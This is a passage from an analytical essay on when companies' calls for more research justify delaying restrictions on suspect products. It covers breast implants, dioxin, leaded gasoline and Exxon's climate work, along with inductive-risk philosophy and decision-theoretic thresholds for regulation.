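The last thing to check is whether the research a company pays for could answer the question in dispute. The 1926 study of leaded gasoline included a check that its tests could detect poisoning. A similar check would probably have shown that the rats in the bisphenol A studies were unsuitable for detecting harm. Much of the research that cigarette companies funded was good but on other subjects, so it couldn't answer the disputed question either.

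Outsiders can answer most of these questions at least partly without a company's files.

| Question | What an outsider can check | What usually takes internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name a result that would change its mind? | Public statements, testimony, study plans registered in advance | Whether it ever meant to accept the result |
| Does it publish adverse findings? | Registered studies with no published results | Results of unregistered studies |
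| Does it say the same in private? | Very little before a leak or a lawsuit | Almost everything |
| Does the proof it demands keep rising? | Its public statements in date order | Whether it planned this |
| Does it hold claims of benefit to the same standard? | Advertisements, beside the evidence they cite | Complaints and failures it kept quiet |
| Does its research address the question? | Methods, choice of animals, length of follow-up | Studies it decided not to run |

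### Silicone breast implants

Silicone breast implants went on sale in the 1960s. By the early 1990s many women blamed them for lupus, arthritis and other diseases throughout the body. In January 1992 David Kessler, the head of the FDA, asked companies to suspend sales while a panel reviewed new information. The next month Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, released hundreds of pages of internal documents.

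Dow Corning said it had known for 20 years that some silicone gel seeped out of its implants, but had not believed that this caused health problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety*, the memos showed that the company was eager to sell a new line of implants and reluctant to study the effects of leaking gel. SourceWatch's *Beauty and the Breast* quotes a 1977 memo in which a marketing executive wrote that he had assured doctors, "with crossed fingers", that the company was studying the gel. Citeline's *Dow Corning Criminal Prosecution for Withholding Silicone Safety Data* reports that a consumer group also alleged the company had left 29 safety studies out of a 1989 report to the FDA. The company said it was checking why.

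Dow Corning made confident claims about the durability of its implants on little evidence. It told patients in leaflets from 1977 to 1979, reproduced by PBS, that the implants should last "for a natural lifetime". No patient had yet had one for much more than 15 years. In December 1977 a company official wrote that ruptures were "still recurring at an inordinate rate".

So the company did badly on at least three of the six questions: private statements, claims of benefit and the research it chose to do. Robert Rylee, who ran its health care businesses, replied that the memos reflected ordinary internal discussion and that science supported the implants' safety. The memos the newspaper described were about leaks and ruptures, and did not show that anyone at Dow Corning privately believed implants caused lupus or cancer.

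The company turned out to be largely right about systemic disease. Congress asked for an independent review, and 13 experts funded only by the government wrote the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). They found no convincing evidence that implants caused lupus, arthritis, breast cancer or nerve disease, according to California Healthline's *Breast Implants*. Two scientific panels appointed by judges had reached much the same conclusion.

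The evidence on breast implants had gaps. Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that the conclusion on autoimmune disease rested on only 17 studies of patients, and that manufacturers or plastic surgeons had helped fund almost all of them. SourceWatch's *Science Under Pressure* reports that in 1996 Kessler and other doctors criticised all 13 studies then available, partly because their samples were too small to rule out rare diseases. That worry was reasonable, and in 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a very rare lymphoma.

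A study of 395,543 female health professionals found more connective tissue disease among the 10,830 who had implants, with a relative risk of 1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.41). A review published in 2000 found no link, but it excluded this study because the women had reported their own illnesses. *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants* objects that including it would have made the overall result statistically significant.

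There was good reason to distrust the largest study, even though leaving it out looks suspicious. About 3 per cent of all the women reported such a disease, or roughly 320 in a group of 10,830. A relative risk of 1.25 adds about 80 cases. False reports from fewer than 1 in 100 of the women with implants would explain the whole difference, if the other women reported accurately. Women who had heard that implants cause lupus might easily have blamed it for aching joints. In another large study, two specialists later checked the medical records for researchers at the National Cancer Institute and thought few of the reported cases were likely to be real.

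The FDA approved silicone implants again in 2006. Some women still report fatigue and pain that they attribute to their implants, and *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation* (Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla, 2024) calls the link with connective tissue disease contentious. The damage around the implant is much better established. *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say* (Zuckerman and Lieberman, 2005) stresses that the institute's 1999 review found frequent local complications, including pain, hardening and rupture, some of them serious. The ruptures showed that the company was wrong to promise that the implants would last.

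### Honest and right are different things

If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, its assurance is evidence of neither safety nor harm. Many people who read the Dow Corning memos in 1992 could reasonably have stopped trusting the company, but they still needed studies comparing women with and without breast implants to find out whether the implants caused disease.

Most good studies of that kind appeared after 1992, so Dow Corning had been right but could not have known it at the time. In 1992 it could truthfully say that nobody had proved a link with systemic disease. Rylee claimed much more when he said that science supported the implants' safety, and the company had been reluctant to do the research that might have justified that claim.

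Sincere people can also misjudge evidence, sometimes by overstating a hazard. The women who told the Institute of Medicine's committee about their illnesses had no product to defend, and many were plainly suffering. But a woman who falls ill after an operation cannot tell from her own case whether she would have fallen ill without it. The anti-smoking groups that Siegel criticised wanted to protect people from a real hazard, but he thought they had exaggerated the science. Mbeki seems to have believed the dissenters he consulted.

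A woman considering implants in 1992 could have checked some of this. She could have compared the company's promise that the implants would last a natural lifetime with the number of years they had been on sale, and asked whether anyone had followed enough women for long enough to detect disease. She would have found that the company's assurances were unreliable, but she would still have had to decide whether to have the operation without good evidence on whether implants caused disease, because it did not yet exist.

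## How strong must the evidence be before a hazard is restricted?

Regulators often have to decide about a hazard before the studies that would settle the question are done, as women considering breast implants did in 1992. Under the more-research defence, regulators would restrict nothing until someone had proved it harmful. A landlord who clears a building at the smell of gas doesn't wait for proof, but still wouldn't clear it for every odd smell. The standard of proof can be too low or too high, and someone has to decide where to set it.

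### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot determine how strong the evidence must be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis. Whoever accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Because how bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

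Carl Hempel later called this problem "inductive risk". In a 1965 essay he pointed out that a rule for accepting hypotheses can lead to four outcomes: accepting a truth, rejecting a falsehood, accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. Choosing a sensible rule requires deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. But Hempel also insisted that values are not evidence. A company's wish that its chemical were harmless, for example, does not make the chemical any more likely to be harmless.

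Rudner and Hempel focused on the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argued that scientists run the same risk much earlier, when they choose their methods and even when they record their data.

### Three readings of the same slides

Her main example is an experiment on dioxins, toxic by-products of burning waste and bleaching paper with chlorine. Researchers at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on slides of the female rats' livers, and pathologists have examined those slides at least three times. The table gives the number of rats with liver tumours in each reading, using figures Douglas reprints. Doses are in billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight per day.

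| Dose | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings showed significantly more tumours at the two higher doses, but the size of the increase differed. At a dose of 10, the share of rats with tumours was about 30 percentage points higher than in untreated rats in the 1978 reading, 35 points higher in 1980 and 16 points higher in 1990. A regulator who drew a straight line down from that dose would have estimated about half as much risk at low doses in 1990 as in 1978. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

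The seven pathologists who did that reading used a newer classification meant to make such judgements clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted, and counted four of seven votes as a consensus. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, which leads to weak regulation, while one who calls them all cancers will raise false alarms, and producers will pay for unnecessary rules.

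The pathologists' knowledge of each rat's dose could not be fully hidden, because livers from the two higher doses often showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise. Hiding the dose normally makes errors fall about equally on treated and untreated rats, but most of the doubtful growths were in these recognisable livers. Douglas concludes that the pathologists could foresee the consequences of their mistakes, and so had to consider which mistake was worse.

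### Deriving the threshold

Rudner and Douglas explain why the stakes matter but do not say how high the threshold should be. Simple arithmetic gives an answer. Suppose that restricting a product costs *C*, whether or not the product is harmful, and prevents any harm it would cause. Leaving a harmful product on sale causes a loss of *L*, and leaving a harmless one on sale causes no loss.

| | Product is harmful | Product is harmless |
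|---|---|---|
| Restrict it | *C* | *C* |
| Leave it on sale | *L* | 0 |

If the probability of harm is *p*, restricting costs *C* for certain and leaving the product on sale costs *pL* on average. Restriction is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

If restriction costs 1 and the harm would cost 10, a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

Statisticians usually start from regrets instead, meaning the extra cost of a wrong decision compared with the right one. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, set out a version of this method that doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. The regret for a false positive is *C*, because the right decision would have cost nothing. The regret for a false negative is *L* − *C* and not *L*, because even the right decision would have cost *C*. Restriction is better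 when

*p*(*L* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

Multiplying out gives *pL* − *pC* > *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides leaves *pL* > *C*, the same condition as before. In the example the regrets are 1 and 9, and at a probability of 10 per cent both sides of the first inequality equal 0.9.

Kaivanto and Steel apply the method to 1991 American figures on lead poisoning. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, and a missed case cost $1,798 more than one that doctors caught. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, or 5.5 per cent. About 12 per cent of people tested could be expected to have lead poisoning, so an average patient was over the threshold even without a test result.

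By this formula, someone who would restrict a product only if harm were at least 95 per cent likely is acting as if *L* were about 5 per cent larger than *C*. For leaded gasoline, that would mean treating the poisoning of the public as barely worse than having to use another fuel.

The formula assumes that a restriction would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles, to 20 per cent in the example. Nobody knows *L* exactly, and *C* and *L* have to be on the same scale, which means putting some value on illness and death. The formula also compares restricting now with never restricting, which leaves out the option of waiting for better information.

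### Why 5 per cent significance is a different kind of threshold

Scientists often call a result statistically significant if a harmless product would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. Because this figure assumes the product is harmless, a significant result does not mean that the product has a 95 per cent probability of being harmful. The threshold *C*/*L* applies to the probability of harm given the result.

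The chance that a chemical flagged by a test is harmful depends partly on how common harmful chemicals are. Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals at a significance level of 5 per cent, so that the test gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and suppose it detects 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If 100 of the chemicals are harmful, the test will flag 80 of them along with 45 harmless ones, so a flagged chemical has a 64 per cent chance of being harmful. If only 10 are harmful, the same test at the same significance level will flag 8 of them and about 50 harmless ones, and the chance falls to 14 per cent.

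A chemical that passes the test may still be likely enough to be harmful that it should be restricted. In the first case, 875 chemicals pass, and 20 of them, or 2.3 per cent, are harmful. If the harm would cost 50 times as much as a restriction, the threshold for restricting a chemical is a 2 per cent chance of harm, so the regulator should restrict even the chemicals with no significant result.

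The best rate of false alarms therefore varies a great deal. For a mediocre tuberculosis test, Kaivanto and Steel calculate that it is 1.6 per cent in the United States, 10 per cent in Romania and 78 per cent in Lusaka province in Zambia, assuming each kind of mistake is as serious in one place as in another. The rates differ only because the disease is more common in some places. Taking account of how common a hazard is doesn't always favour more precaution. Some critics say that 5 per cent is too strict when missing a hazard is ten times worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that 5 per cent could still be right, or even too lenient, if nearly all the suspected hazards are harmless.

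Small studies can also easily miss a real hazard. In all three readings of the dioxin slides, rats on the lowest dose had no more tumours than untreated rats, and some toxicologists took this as evidence that the dose was safe. But if that dose caused a tumour in 1 rat in 100, there would still be a 60 per cent chance that it caused none in the 50 rats tested. The same risk would cause 10,000 cases in a million people.

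Researchers would need nearly 15,000 rats in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. Douglas reports that a study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so at the same price per rat the larger study would cost about $440 million. Whether a safe dose exists matters to regulators, because countries that assumed one allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

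A company can truthfully say that such a study found no significant increase, and many readers will take this to mean there was no increase. Austin Bradford Hill complained in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that his colleagues made this mistake "far too often".

### Bradford Hill's graded standard

In the same lecture, Hill argued that the evidence needed depends on what people would have to give up. He wanted very strong evidence before making them give up cigarettes, but he did not mean that officials should wait until every critic had been answered. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

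Hill's examples are mostly about *C*. For example, he thought a woman would lose little if officials wrongly restricted a drug for morning sickness. Phillips and Goodman call this example poorly chosen because it dismisses what the women might want. One such drug, Bendectin, was popular before its withdrawal and has since regained its reputation.

Hill said less about *L*, which can change how strong the evidence must be. Giving up cigarettes is a real loss to people who enjoy them, but by his own figures, doctors who smoked 25 or more a day died of lung cancer at about 32 times the rate of non-smokers. If *C* and *L* are both large, the threshold may be no higher than for the morning sickness drug.

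Hill's caution makes more sense given that he was talking about *making* people stop. Different measures against the same product require different strengths of evidence. Suppose a ban imposes a burden of 1 and prevents a harm of 10 if the product is dangerous, while a warning label imposes a burden of 0.02 and prevents a twentieth of the harm, or 0.5. The ban is justified if the probability of danger is above 10 per cent, and the label if it is above 4 per cent. At 6 per cent, a government should require the label and leave the product on sale.

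### Should scientists leave the threshold to others?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A toxicologist, for example, would report a 12 per cent chance that a chemical causes cancer, and a regulator would compare that number with *C*/*L*.

Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 12 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 12 per cent, which could also be wrong. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this unpersuasive, because doubt about a probability can be included in the probability. A toxicologist who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 4 or 20 per cent can report 12. She can also say how much she expects new data to change the figure.

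Douglas's better reply is that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. A pathologist, for example, has to decide how to classify each growth. MacGillivray answers that scientists can repeat the analysis with different choices and report all the results. In the dioxin case, the regulator would receive all three columns of the table.

Jeffrey's division of labour avoids counting the stakes twice. The threshold already takes them into account, so a pathologist who counts doubtful growths as cancers to be safe duplicates the caution of a regulator who sets a low threshold. An estimate that would otherwise be 6 per cent might become 12 and cross a threshold of 10. But the division can never be complete. Ten either-or choices allow 1,024 versions of an analysis, and nobody will report them all, so some judgements will stay hidden in the final number.

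Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Someone can believe that a wild mushroom is edible and still not eat it. Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought that only scientific aims, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should guide that choice. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that no one has successfully answered either Jeffrey's objection or Levi's. Hill would have agreed with part of this, since he said that the scientific judgement itself should not depend on the consequences.

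The distinction works well for private beliefs, but less well for public statements. Douglas points out that people treat a scientist's word as authoritative and act on it. When the 1926 committee on leaded gasoline announced that there were no good grounds for a ban, it was advising on what to do. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but concludes that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

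*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) defends value-free thresholds by arguing that a scientific conclusion is justified by the reliability of the method over many uses, not by certainty in a single case. Their earlier draft, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, says a shared threshold is useful because, if one team accepts results at the 1 per cent level and another accepts them at 9 per cent because it worries more about the harm, readers cannot treat the two teams' findings as equally well supported. Basing a threshold on values doesn't make it less arbitrary either. A team that chooses 9 per cent to protect women from a drug that might cause breast cancer still can't explain why a result at 8.99 per cent should count and one at 9.01 per cent should not.

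This is a good argument for common standards in journals, but it is weaker against *C*/*L*, which does explain why a threshold should be nearer 10 per cent than 50, even though the cost estimates are rough. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also say that a significance test only helps scientists decide whether to accept a piece of data, and cannot by itself establish a claim such as "smoking causes cancer". It also cannot by itself settle whether a regulator should restrict cigarettes.

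Conventions can also reflect the values of the people who established them. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, accepts that a student who applies the 5 per cent rule without understanding it is not expressing her own values. But whoever established the rule made a trade-off between two kinds of error, and people may keep applying the rule long after they would have rejected that trade-off.

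### Whose losses count?

If values may help set the threshold, a company can use its own values to set a high one. Suppose again that a restriction would cost 1 and the harm would cost 10. The company would bear most of the cost of the restriction, but it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm through lawsuits. Its customers would bear the rest of both costs.

| Whose losses | Cost of restriction | Cost of harm | Threshold |
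|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| The customers' | 0.2 | 9 | about 2% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 10 | 10% |

At a 50 per cent probability of harm, the maker could report the evidence honestly, do the arithmetic correctly and sincerely conclude that nobody should restrict the product yet.

Douglas's main safeguard doesn't prevent a manufacturer from asking for more evidence because a false alarm would be expensive. In later work, she allowed values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not a direct one, as a reason to believe something. A manufacturer would break her rule if it believed its product was harmless because the alternative would be bad for business.

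Holman and Wilholt (2022) name this difficulty in *The new demarcation problem*. Philosophers used to try to separate science from pseudoscience, and Holman and Wilholt want to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of values in science. They describe what a good solution would have to achieve, but do not claim to have found one. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"?* (2022) looks at fifty years of environmental and health policy and expresses doubt that a single test will work everywhere.

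The maker in the example calculates correctly but uses the wrong threshold, one based on its own losses, to decide about a risk that falls mostly on other people. A threshold based on everyone's losses is a better starting point, because it counts both the company's profits and its customers' illnesses. But it isn't obviously fair, since many small savings can outweigh a few deaths. Laboratory results cannot settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's. MacGillivray asks why scientists' own values should settle it, when scientists are unelected and not typical of the public, and the same question applies to companies.

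Rudner thought that scientists could become more objective by being precise about their value judgements. A company that calls for more research could likewise publish its estimates of *C* and *L*, say whose losses it has included, and name the probability at which it would stop selling the product. Others could then dispute the numbers.

Some cases would remain unclear even then. The pathologists who reread the dioxin slides in 1990 found fewer tumours than were found in 1978 at every dose, and even in rats given no dioxin. This suggests they were using a stricter definition of a tumour, not just trying to clear the chemical. But a stricter definition also helped the paper industry, which had asked for the new reading.

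## When is it right to wait for more research?

A regulator who learns that a product may be harmful has to decide whether someone should study it and whether the company may keep selling it in the meantime. The more-research defence combines these decisions, so that agreeing to the study seems to mean agreeing to the sales. Health services that pay for new treatments separate them. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* explains that an agency can approve a treatment while researchers collect more data ("approval with research"), or withhold its decision until they have finished ("only in research").

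Suppose people would use a product for another 20 years. Restricting it would cost 10 a year, and leaving it on sale would cost 50 a year if it is harmful. A two-year study would settle whether it is harmful, and we assume for now that the study is free.

At a 30 per cent chance of harm, keeping the product on sale during the two-year study costs 2 × 0.3 × 50 = 30 on average. The 30 per cent chance of 18 years of restriction afterwards adds 54, for a total of 84. Restricting the product during the study costs 20 plus the same 54, for a total of 74.

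| Policy | Expected cost at a 30% chance of harm | Expected cost at a 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 300 | 100 |
| Always restrict | 200 | 200 |
| Study it and keep selling meanwhile | 84 | 28 |
| Study it and restrict it meanwhile | 74 | 38 |

The study is well worth doing in both columns, but continuing sales during it is the better choice only at 10 per cent. The last two policies cost the same after the study, so the choice between them depends only on the two years of the study. Restriction is cheaper during that time if the chance of harm is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. The regulator would use the same threshold for those two years if nobody were doing research.

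### What a study is worth

*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a ceiling on what research can be worth, set by the chance that today's decision is wrong and the cost of being wrong. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the best decision without a study is to restrict the product. There is a 70 per cent chance that this wastes 200, so a perfect and immediate answer would be worth 140. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, the best decision is to leave the product on sale. There is a 10 per cent chance that this costs 1,000 instead of the 200 for restriction, so the answer would be worth 80. Because the study takes two years, its value falls to 126 in the first case and 72 in the second.

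Real studies cost money. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which collecting information is worthwhile only between two thresholds. If the study in the example costs 20, it is worth doing when the chance of harm is between about 3 and 89 per cent. Below that range the regulator should leave the product alone, and above it the regulator should restrict the product without a study.

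A company may value the same study very differently. Suppose a restriction costs 10 a year, of which the company pays 8, and the product does 50 a year in harm, of which the company bears only 5. The company would then lose money by restricting the product, even if it knew the product was harmful. No result would change what the company wants to do, so the study wouldn't help it decide, but the company could still use the study as a reason to keep selling.

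### A study that never ends

If the study takes *T* years, the expected cost at a 30 per cent chance of harm is 60 + 12*T* with the product on sale and 60 + 7*T* with it restricted. If a regulator allows sales because the answer is two years away, the expected cost is 84. If the answer never comes, the cost rises to 300, the same as if nobody had planned a study.

At a 10 per cent chance of harm, continued sales have a lower expected cost than restriction if the study takes the same time either way. But the study may take longer if the product stays on sale. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a paper on health technology, reports that early adoption often proves to be a "research killer", because the economic interest in collecting evidence fades once a product is in use. Suppose a company that cannot sell finishes the study in two years, for an expected cost of 38. With the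 product on sale, the expected cost is 20 + 4*T*, which passes 38 after four and a half years. If allowing sales would make the study take longer than that, the regulator should restrict the product even at a 10 per cent chance of harm.

After Ethyl suspended sales of leaded gasoline, the US government finished its study in seven months. But once its committee found no grounds for a ban, the government never ran the follow-up study.

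### Harm that cannot be undone

The example so far assumes that restricting the product stops the harm at once. That was not true of asbestos, because the diseases it causes take years to appear. Suppose that, if the product is harmful, each year of use causes another 60 of harm that appears later whatever anyone does. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, the expected loss from selling during the two-year study is now 40, while the expected loss from restricting is still 38. The chance of harm above which restricting is the better choice falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.

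*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty can be a reason to restrict an activity when the decision is irreversible. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for land that its owner can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards.

Say that developing the land now brings 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Keeping it wild brings nothing at first. In the second period the wild land will turn out to be worth either 10 or 80, with equal chances, so 45 on average. An owner who compares averages will develop now, for a total of 60, because waiting seems to offer only the better of 45 and 50. But an owner who waits will find out what the wild land is worth before choosing. If it is worth 10 she develops it and gets 50, and if it is worth 80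 she keeps it. Her average is 65, so she should wait. The *option value* is

average of the best choices − best of the average choices = 65 − 50 = 15

Option value is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still do what she would have done anyway. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it does require something to learn. An OECD cost-benefit manual lists its three ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information.

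Companies also ask to wait for more research, but when the harm is permanent, selling the product is the irreversible step. If two years of sales would make the product impossible to withdraw, selling it during the study carries an expected loss of 100 at a 10 per cent chance of harm. That is the same as never restricting it, because the study's result would come too late to use.

The prospect of better science can be a reason to use either more or less of a suspect substance now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies that face the same risk from a substance whose damage depends on total use over time. Only one of them expects to learn more about the risk. That society can use more at first because it will adjust its later use to what it learns. But this also makes its later use less predictable, and a cautious society might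 use less now to prepare for that.

Caution wins only if *prudence* is more than twice *risk aversion*. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people have more, and prudence measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. If *v*(*c*) is the value of consuming *c*, then

risk aversion = −*v*″/*v*′  prudence = −*v*‴/*v*″

In a common model, an extra unit is worth *c*^−*γ*. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds when *γ* is less than 1. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle whether it holds.

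Irreversibility favours caution whatever the value of *γ*. In one of their simulations, with *γ* at 0.5, better information cut early use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not clean up what had accumulated. With *γ* at 2, better information increased early use if cleaning up was possible, and the two effects worked in opposite directions if it was not.

### Restrictions that are hard to lift

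Restrictions can be irreversible as well. Pindyck (2006) points out in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that companies cannot recover what they spend on equipment to reduce pollution if the pollution turns out to be harmless. These sunk costs are a reason to wait, even though lasting damage is a reason to act early.

Suppose restricting the product also means scrapping machinery worth 40. If the regulator restricts first, that loss is certain, and the expected cost rises from 74 to 114. If the regulator allows sales during the study, the machinery is scrapped only if the product proves harmful. The chance of that is 30 per cent, so the expected cost rises by 12, from 84 to 96. Allowing sales during the study now has the lower expected cost, although the evidence of harm is the same.

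Politics can also keep a restriction in place. A temporary ban that in practice lasts the full 20 years costs 200, compared with 84 for continuing during the study. The American suspension of silicone breast implants in 1992 lasted until 2006, seven years after an independent review had found no convincing link with systemic disease. The implants also ruptured, which was another reason for care. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage.

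This is a better argument for continuing than saying only that harm is unproven, but it needs figures to support it. If a company invests heavily in a suspect product during the study, restricting the product later will cost more. The company should not be able to cite that investment as a reason for more delay.

### Knowledge that comes only from use

Restricting a product may stop people from learning whether it is harmful. If the study in the example needs customers, banning the product during the study costs 200 and produces no answer. Continuing sales costs 84 at a 30 per cent chance of harm, and stays cheaper than a ban until the chance of harm reaches 71 per cent.

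Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if regulators can discover AI's harms only through use, and can reverse that use, even a fairly pessimistic regulator may do best to allow it. If laboratory work would reveal the harms anyway, learning gives no extra reason to allow use. When use is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow adoption to learn more, and a pessimistic one may still want to allow a little use to gather evidence. Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where a technology changes how people behave, since some effects appear only when many people have it.

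Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. If a harmful technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, ten years without one lower a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful to about 13 per cent. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster, and that companies which bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too fast. But years without a disaster are reassuring only if the harm would have shown by then, so ten such years are almost no evidence about a disease that takes 20 years to appear.

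Learning from use rarely requires everyone to use the product. If a tenth of the customers in the example could supply the answer in two years, a trial with them and a restriction on everyone else would cost 75, almost as little as a study that needs no customers. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose such a policy, with a limited trial where needed, followed by release or withdrawal. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also prefers small experiments to a pause. But a small trial can miss a harm that builds up only with widespread use, as lead did in street air.

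*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and over time. It recommends that regulators cap how far a company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The cap leaves a company free to go slower if it privately learns of a danger, while preventing a company that cares too little about other people's losses from going faster.

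### When uncertainty makes the expected damage worse

Companies usually present uncertainty as a reason to do less. But if damage grows faster than exposure, being unsure of the exposure raises the expected damage. Suppose damage equals the square of exposure. An exposure known to be 3 causes damage of 9. An even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 has the same average exposure, but the expected damage is

(1.5² + 4.5²)/2 = (2.25 + 20.25)/2 = 11.25

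When exposure is uncertain, the bad case adds more damage than the good case removes, so the expected damage is higher than when exposure is certain. A measure that cut exposure by a tenth would reduce the expected damage by 19 per cent either way, or by 1.7 when exposure is certain and by 2.1 when it is uncertain.

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) shows that greater uncertainty about how far the planet will warm means greater expected damage, provided that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. Exxon's 1982 briefing estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, and treated the uncertainty as a reason to postpone changes in energy use. If damage grows with the square of warming, the expected damage from an even chance of 1.3°C or 3.1°C is about 17 per cent higher than the damage from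 a certain 2.2°C, the midpoint.

The effect of uncertainty on average damage depends on how damage grows with exposure. If damage is proportional to exposure, uncertainty doesn't change the average, and if damage grows more slowly than exposure, uncertainty lowers it. The cost of a restriction can also grow faster than its strictness. Pindyck gives an example in which uncertainty about that cost doubles its expected value, which is a reason for a weaker restriction.

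These calculations include only harms that someone has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses the argument that, if most surprises are unpleasant, counting only known risks makes a poorly understood option look safer than it is. That is a reason to raise the estimate of harm more for a new chemical than for one in use for a century, though nobody can say by how much.

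### When delay is justified

Continuing to sell a suspect product during research is reasonable under these conditions:

- The harm expected during the study, including harm that will appear later, is less than the cost of a restriction over the same period. That cost includes the difficulty of lifting the restriction and any knowledge lost because of it.
- The study can answer the question, and the regulator has said which result would lead to a restriction.
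- The study has an end date, and a restriction takes effect if there is no answer by then.
- Use doesn't grow so much in the meantime that the regulator could no longer withdraw the product.

For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

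Exxon had a disputable case for waiting in 1982. Its scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, so the company could say what evidence it was waiting for and roughly when to expect it. Replacing power stations early would also have been expensive. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year of waiting added warming that a later policy could not easily remove. The evidence came in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found a human influence on the climate, but ExxonMobil was still calling the science insufficient in 2000.

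## When should a maker have to prove its product safe?

A regulator may know how strong the evidence must be and how long it is reasonable to wait, but still have no evidence to judge because nobody has done the research. An untested product stays on sale if critics have to supply the evidence, whereas requiring the maker to supply it keeps the product off the market until the maker has tested it.

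The precautionary principle has a strong version, which says when a maker must prove its product safe, and a mild version, which does not. Governments adopted the mild version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This rejects the idea that a product must be proved harmful before anyone restricts it. But a government can follow Principle 15 and still do nothing if it thinks the damage would be minor or the measure too expensive.

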